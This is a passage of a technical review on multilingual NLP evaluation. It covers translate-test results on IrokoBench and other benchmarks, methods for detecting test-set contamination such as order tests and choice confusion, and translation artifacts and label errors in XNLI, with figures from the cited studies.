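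A narrower test used 194 inference pairs in which the teencode version changed only the word "không" ("not") in the hypothesis, replacing it with a short form. LAYA's accuracy fell from 67.0 to 44.9 per cent, and it predicted "contradiction" much less often, apparently because it missed the negation. Jev's accuracy fell from 83.0 to 78.4 per cent.

The effect of spelling varies between languages. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect language models, found that incorrect accents in Italian reduced models' accuracy by about 10 per cent, while writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet reduced it by 60 per cent. Without diacritics, Jev's macro-F1 fell by about 14 per cent of its original value. Ha and colleagues did not run the test on fine-tuned PhoBERT, so it is unknown whether a fine-tuned model would perform better. Fine-tuning on informal posts would at least have given an encoder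 labelled examples of some of these spellings.

### Translating the text into English first

Translate-test, the method of translating each text into English before classifying it, changes the language of the text itself. *IrokoBench* compares this with direct classification on inference pairs that professional translators had put into African languages. The team used NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, to turn the pairs back into English. The accuracies for African languages are averages over 16 of them:

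| Model | English originals | African languages, direct | African languages, translated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfroXLMR-76L, fine-tuned on English | 88.2 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 64.3 | 52.1 |
| Aya-101 | 67.0 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.8 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

Translation helped two open models that were weak in African languages but badly hurt GPT-4o. Even if GPT-4o reads these languages better than NLLB-200 translates them, that can't fully explain its drop. AfroXLMR-76L scored 63.6 on the same translations, although it was no better than GPT-4o on the English originals, so the translations evidently kept enough of the meaning. GPT-4o also fell from 82.3 to 73.8 on pairs translated from French, while AfroXLMR-76L stayed at about 83. Machine-translated English, or its combination with the prompt, seems to have made the task harder for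 GPT-4o.

The Lingala inference results look like a data error, perhaps labels attached to the wrong sentence pairs. All five models scored between 31 and 34 per cent, with or without translation, which is what guessing would give. Yet GPT-4o answered 61 per cent of IrokoBench's Lingala exam questions correctly, so it can read the language.

When translation raises a score, the simplest interpretation is that the model could already do the task but read the language poorly. Gemma's results fit this well. Its accuracy rose from 35.8 to 52.3 in Oromo but fell slightly in Swahili, where it had already scored 57.0. Newer results on multiple-choice exam questions follow the same pattern. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, ran DeepSeek-v3.1 both ways and also reported how often at least one way succeeded, which makes it possible to work out the last two columns:

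| Language | Direct | Translated first | Right only when direct | Right only when translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| German | 84.6 | 85.5 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| Yorùbá | 39.0 | 61.6 | 11.2 | 33.8 |

Even in Yorùbá, translation turned 11 per cent of the answers from right to wrong. In German, it changed the outcome on 12 per cent of the questions but raised the score by less than a point. A language model also produced the translations. If that model was DeepSeek, it understood Yorùbá well enough to translate many questions that it could not answer correctly in Yorùbá.

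Translation can also remove difficulties unrelated to reading the language. In the same experiment, it raised accuracy in Korean from 36.1 to 84.8. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little Korean, but it reached 77.6 in a related test when prompted to reason in Korean. The low score more likely came from a failure to give or parse the answer in the expected form. Without Korean, the average gain from translation falls from 9.2 points to 4.9.

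*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) raises the same doubt. A Llama model scored 17.9 per cent on Romanian claims, 50.5 after translation, and 80 on English originals. Guessing among five verdicts would average 20 per cent, so unless the task had more than five, poor Romanian was probably not Llama's only problem.

The wording of a translation also affects scores. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models on two translations of the same XNLI pairs into the same languages. The models averaged 81.2 per cent on the human translations and 87.1 per cent on translations by a language model. If one translation can be six points easier than another, translating a text into plain English could help even a model that reads the original well. Translating into English has a further advantage on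 benchmarks like IrokoBench's, because their texts were first written in English and translation partly restores them. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) found that nearly all the English originals of IrokoBench's inference pairs also appear word for word in XNLI, so a model may have seen them before.

Texts first written in the target language avoid this last problem. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) classified Luxembourgish news comments with GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model. Translating the comments helped only a little overall, DeepSeek seemed to do better on the originals, and correcting the machine translations by hand did not help. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that translating text before checking it for toxic language worked better in six of seven languages with little text online, but only slightly better across all the languages tested.

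For fine-tuned encoders, the result also depends on the training texts. A translate-test classifier usually learns from human-written English but then has to classify machine-translated English. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (2023) identifies this mismatch, along with weak translation software, as a neglected reason for low scores. Kathunia, Kaif and colleagues (2024), in *Sentiment Analysis Across Languages*, avoided the mismatch by fine-tuning XLM-R on translated Amazon reviews. Its F1 on positive and negative reviews was 0.90 in Spanish before and after translation, but fell from 0.90 to 0.83 in Japanese. Translation may not be the only cause of the drop in Japanese, because the translated version used 20,000 reviews from each of five languages together, while the original used 50,000 from one language.

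## Checks for leaked test data and translation effects

A model's zero-shot score can be too high if its training data included the test. Translation can also make a non-English score too low by changing what the test measures. These errors don't reflect how well a model transfers a skill, and readers can't detect them from the score alone.

### Four ways to see a test in advance

| What the training data contain | Example | Effect on the score |
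|---|---|---|
| The test texts alone | The sentences of SIB-200, which come from FLORES, a public translation benchmark | The wording becomes familiar, but the answers stay unknown |
| The test texts with their labels | A copy of the dataset file | The model can recall answers |
| The same items in another language | English XNLI, before a test in Swahili | The model can recall answers if it connects the two versions |
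| Other labelled texts for the same task | The dataset's public training split | The model learns how the annotators used the labels |

The first three are forms of test-set contamination. In *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) compiled 566 reports on whether particular datasets appear in particular models or training collections. Validation or test items from XNLI and the Amazon reviews corpus appeared in four large collections of pre-training text: C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama v2. The database counts any share above zero, so these reports do not show that whole test sets leaked. But Amazon shows the star rating next to each review, so a web crawler could collect texts and labels together without finding the dataset.

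Tweets and their labels usually appear separately. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a study of hate speech, says it is highly likely that models have seen the texts of public Twitter datasets, but that it is harder to tell whether they have seen the labels.

The last row of the table, task contamination, takes its name from Li and Flanigan's *Task Contamination* (2023). Task contamination often happens in instruction tuning, when developers fine-tune a generative model on many tasks written as requests. A model trained on AfriSenti's public training tweets has in effect had in-domain fine-tuning, even if no test tweet leaked and researchers report its score as zero-shot.

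Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, but not on a related benchmark. The related benchmark is a weak control because the model was close to guessing on it. When reworded questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, about the rate the team estimated for real training data, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. The experiments used English reasoning and programming tests, so the gain for sentiment or topic classification could be quite different.

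Fine-tuned encoders share some of this risk. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pre-trained BERT on English Wikipedia mixed with copies of labelled film reviews, then fine-tuned it. With 200 copies of each review, its accuracy was almost 40 points higher on test reviews it had seen in pre-training than on unseen ones. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, the difference was less than a point, although BERT could still recall some of the labels. An encoder can therefore memorise a label without using it after fine-tuning.

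mBERT learned only from Wikipedia, so it is unlikely to have seen many labelled test items. XLM-R learned from web pages and is more exposed. The risk is probably greater for generative models, because, according to work that Magar and Schwartz cite, encoders like BERT memorise about a tenth as much. Public encoders that someone has already fine-tuned may also have trained on the dataset used to test them, as XLM-EMO had with SemEval-2018.

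### Searching the training data

If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test items. The usual methods look for shared strings, such as a run of 13 words or 50 characters. They find exact copies but often miss rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' filters on reworded duplicates of programming problems they had found in Olmo 3's data. Together, the filters caught 11 per cent of the duplicates from one benchmark and 0.6 per cent from another.

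Filtering can also miss exact copies. Olmo 3's developers filtered their training data and reported scores on ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, but at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test set was in one of the model's training datasets. They have since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the data were public.

### Testing for the published order

Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers have to look for signs of a leak in the model's behaviour. A public dataset is a file with its items in a fixed order. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, while a model that never saw it has no reason to prefer that order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this idea into a test:

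1. Cut the test set into about 50 blocks, keeping the published order.
2. Calculate the log-probability that the model gives to each block.
3. Shuffle the items within each block, calculate the log-probability again, and average the results over 50 or more shuffles.
4. Subtract this average from the log-probability of the published order, and use a t-test to check whether the mean difference across blocks is above zero.

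The contamination test was tried on a 1.4-billion-parameter model with test sets planted in its training data. For a test set planted ten times, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰. The method missed all three test sets planted only once and became reliable at around four copies.

Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, applied the test to seven models and seven benchmarks. It flagged 45 of the 49 combinations, including XNLI in all seven models and PAWS-X in six. With their threshold of 0.0013, chance alone would produce at least one false alarm in only about one such study in 16.

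A model can assign a higher probability to the published order for reasons other than contamination. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because the test flagged them even in models that could not have seen them. If XNLI's three pairs for each premise stay next to each other, any model will assign the published order a higher probability, because a repeated sentence is easy to predict. Ahuja and colleagues report no check on a model too old to have seen the benchmarks, which would have revealed this effect. However, they also list earlier results from *MEGAVERSE* (2023) that show no contamination with XNLI in three older models. Repeated premises should have triggered the test there too, so they may not be the whole explanation.

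Studies also disagree about whether the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B is contaminated with FLORES. Ahuja and colleagues flagged it as contaminated, while *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) uses it as the uncontaminated comparison because it is "reportedly clean".

Even a correct flag does not measure how much the leak raised the score. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) still relies on these results in its table of contaminated benchmarks, where all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The order test also needs the probability of every token in the test set, so outside researchers cannot run it on GPT-6 Luna.

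A negative result rules out little more than the presence of several exact copies of the test set, in its published order, in the training data. The model may still have seen a single copy, a shuffled or translated version, or thousands of other labelled examples.

### Comparing older and newer datasets

A model cannot have trained on a dataset that did not exist when its developer collected the training data. Li and Flanigan therefore paired 12 models with 16 English classification datasets and sorted the 192 pairs by whether the dataset came out before or after the model's training data was collected. Models beat the majority baseline, which always predicts the most common class, significantly more often on datasets that came out before the collection date.

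Fine-tuned models did not score lower on newer datasets, which suggests that those datasets are not simply harder. Li and Flanigan also asked each model to write out training examples for each task. In 51 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model produced no examples. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairs.

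This result is weaker evidence of leaks than it seems, because many of the 51 pairs involve models such as GPT-J and OPT, which were not trained to follow instructions and might have failed on any unfamiliar task. It gives good reason to doubt the high zero-shot scores of that period, but it doesn't show that a current model's scores come from leaks.

A model may also have seen test data before the dataset was released. GPT-3 models were tested on FOMC, a dataset of statements about monetary policy, before its publication, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used the test requests for training. A new dataset can also contain old texts, as IrokoBench's inference pairs do.

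Asking a model for training examples is also unreliable when the model produces none, because the examples may still have been in its training data. The public fine-tuning data of Alpaca, an early open model, contained eight examples of an English sentiment task, but Alpaca did not reproduce any when asked. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) points out that companies may also block their models from repeating training text word for word.

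### Leaks that cross languages

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained two models on translated test sets and then tested them on the English originals. The table gives the English accuracy of one of them, Llama 3 8B:

| Test | No leak | Leak in English | Leak in Spanish | Leak in French | Leak in German | Leak in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
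| MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 65.3 | 71.1 |
| MathQA | 42.0 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 88.2 | 86.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 91.6 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 61.2 | 56.2 |

The models went through each test set 36 times, far more than is likely by accident, so the table shows possible rather than typical effects. For a translated benchmark such as XNLI, leakage from English into other languages is more likely, but its effect seems to be weaker. The team trained Llama on each of eight language versions of MMLU and tested it on several. Training on the English version gave the second-lowest average score.

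The order test flagged only one of the 42 models trained on translations, fewer than the roughly two false alarms expected at the team's threshold of 0.05. It also missed four of the six models trained on the English test itself, perhaps because the training did not preserve the order of the questions.

Yao and colleagues proposed a different check, called choice confusion. They replace the wrong options for each question with correct answers to other questions, so that a question about a capital city might offer Paris, photosynthesis, 1789 and oxygen. This makes the test much easier for a model that understands the question, but a model that has only memorised correct answers will have trouble choosing because it will recognise all four. On MMLU, the clean Llama's score rose from 63.8 to 90.1, while the score of the one trained on French translations fell from 79.2 to 36.5.

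The choice confusion check can raise false alarms. It flagged Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, because its MMLU score hardly rose on the easier version, from 24 to 25 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so Phi-2 more likely failed to handle the format than benefited from leaked answers. The check also doesn't work for sentiment or inference tasks, where every item has the same options.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, found smaller gains with lighter training. They fine-tuned four models on English MMLU questions, with or without Arabic translations of the test questions. The translations raised English accuracy from 57.7 to 69.0 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 55.3 to 58.1 for Qwen3 1.7B. The study included no models trained on Arabic translations of other questions, so some of the gain may come from extra training. A common detection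 method based on unusually high token probabilities did no better than chance at identifying the leaked questions.

One check for leaked test data is to put each question to the model in English, Arabic and French and count how often all three answers agree. With four options, random guessing would produce agreement 1 time in 16. When half the test questions had leaked, agreement rose from 9 to 80 per cent for Qwen but only modestly for Mistral, whose accuracy rose most. A good multilingual model would also tend to give the same answer in each language, so high agreement on a sentiment test would be very weak evidence of a leak.

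### Shared words lost in translation

XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately. Suppose an English premise and hypothesis both mention "kids" on a "couch". A Spanish translator might write "niños" and "sofá" in one sentence and "chicos" and "sillón" in the other. Both translations are correct, but the two sentences no longer share those words. Fine-tuned inference models tend to predict entailment when the sentences share many words, so they can make more errors on the translated pairs even if they process Spanish perfectly.

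Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, found that XLM-R, after fine-tuning on English, predicted entailment for 32.4 per cent of the English pairs in XNLI but only 27.0 per cent of the translated ones. Each class makes up a third of the dataset. Adjusting the model's output so that it chose each class equally often raised average accuracy from 81.0 to 82.4 per cent, without further training.

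They also changed the training data. In one version, they translated the English training pairs into Finnish and back, which produces English that has lost some of its shared words. To see whether any improvement was specific to translated tests, they had native speakers write 2,490 new inference pairs in Spanish:

| Training data for XLM-R | XNLI in Spanish (translated) | New pairs written in Spanish |
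|---|---|---|
| Original English | 85.5 | 81.0 |
| English, translated into Finnish and back | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 87.1 | 81.1 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 87.5 | 81.3 |

Training on translated text added 1 to 2 points on the translated test and almost nothing on the Spanish originals. Finnish training data worked nearly as well as Spanish, so most of the benefit of translate-train here came from using translated text rather than from matching the test language. Training on Finnish, which is not an XNLI language, cut the transfer gap across XNLI's 14 non-English languages from 10.0 points to 7.3.

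The same effect may explain why Turc and colleagues got better results on XNLI from German and Russian translations than from the English original, even with human translations, which lose shared words too. It would also fit German's much smaller lead on the Amazon reviews, which were not translated.

Translation can reduce the number of words that the two sentences in an inference pair share. This problem doesn't arise in tasks with a single text, such as topic or sentiment classification. It is most likely to distort comparisons between a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted model on translated inference pairs. If the prompted model relies less on shared words, the translation will put the encoder at a disadvantage.

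### Labels that no longer fit

A translation can also make the label wrong. One English pair in XNLI has the premise "That was, that was a pretty scary day" and the hypothesis "It was a relaxing day", which is a contradiction. The Urdu translator took "pretty" to mean beautiful and left out "scary", so the Urdu premise describes a beautiful day. A model that answers "neutral" is correct for the Urdu pair, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. The XNLI paper reports a similar case in Chinese, where "upright" became "sitting upright" and contradicted a premise about standing.

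When Conneau and colleagues checked the labels in French, they found almost no damage. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, repeated the check with native speakers of Hindi and Urdu, using 200 pairs for each row:

| Text | New label matches the original |
|---|---|
| English original | 90.5% |
| Hindi, XNLI's translation | 66.5% |
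| Hindi, Google Translate | 80% |
| Urdu, XNLI's translation | 60% |
| Urdu, Google Translate | 71% |

The professional translations did worse than Google's in both languages. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) reports a smaller drop, from 71 per cent in English to 63 in Myanmar. The low English figure means that annotators often disagreed with the original labels even without translation.

The share of bad Urdu labels may be lower than 40 per cent, because some of the native speakers' disagreements may be mistakes. XLM-R matched the original labels on 74 per cent of the Urdu pairs, well above the speakers' rate. The model may also have used clues that remain even in a bad translation. Conneau and colleagues found that a word for "no", "not" or "never" is among the two strongest clues to contradiction in every XNLI language.

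Agrawal and colleagues also tested XLM-R on Google's translations of the same pairs. Its average transfer gap fell from 7.5 points to 4.5, and its gap in Urdu fell from 13.6 to 6.3. They emphasise a lower average gap of 2.7 points, but they got that figure by translating the text back into English, so the model wasn't tested on text in the other language. Machine translation is more literal, which may make the task easier, so bad professional translations probably explain only part of the difference. Still, a much higher score on machine translations is a warning sign that is easy to check for. The difference was 7.3 points in Urdu and 2.1 in French.

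### Private, native and paired test sets

Keeping a test set off the internet, as the South Slavic team did with most of its data, prevents it from being copied into training data by accident, but a model can still train on other labelled data for the same task. Testing a hosted model also means sending the texts to its developer, as happened with FOMC. Outsiders can't check private labels, so an error like the one in the Urdu example could go unnoticed for years.

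New texts written in the target language avoid translation errors and, at least until they are published, leaks. They may matter most for small languages, where the few available texts tend to be reused widely. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* gives this reuse as a reason to expect more contamination in such languages, and its West Frisian dataset uses unpublished text. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) describes searching FineWeb-2, a very large web collection, for its new Korean maths questions, though such a search can miss reworded copies. New texts are less useful for measuring transfer, because they may be harder or easier than the English ones.

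Paired versions of a test have the same content in each language. Artetxe and colleagues recommend writing the items in a language other than English, then translating them into English and the other test languages. If the originals must be in English, they advise translating whole documents so that the translator sees both sentences of a pair. Translators worked this way on XQuAD, a question-answering test, and training on translated text did not clearly improve results on it.

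With originals in both languages, it is possible to estimate how much of a gap comes from translation. Artetxe and colleagues had their Spanish pairs translated into English, and XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, scored 81.0 on the Spanish and only 77.5 on the English. Suppose that moving from English to Spanish costs the model t points and that translating a test costs c points in either direction. In XNLI the Spanish is the translation, so the two costs add up. In the new dataset the English is the translation, so they work against each other:

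t + c = 90.5 − 85.5 = 5.0

t − c = 77.5 − 81.0 = −3.5

This gives a t of about 0.8 and a c of about 4.3, so most of XNLI's five-point gap for Spanish would come from translation. The estimate is rough because the two datasets contain different kinds of text and translation may not lower accuracy equally in both directions. Spanish is also one of the easiest languages for XLM-R. The loss from transfer is probably larger for Urdu or Swahili, but calculating it this way would require inference pairs originally written in those languages.
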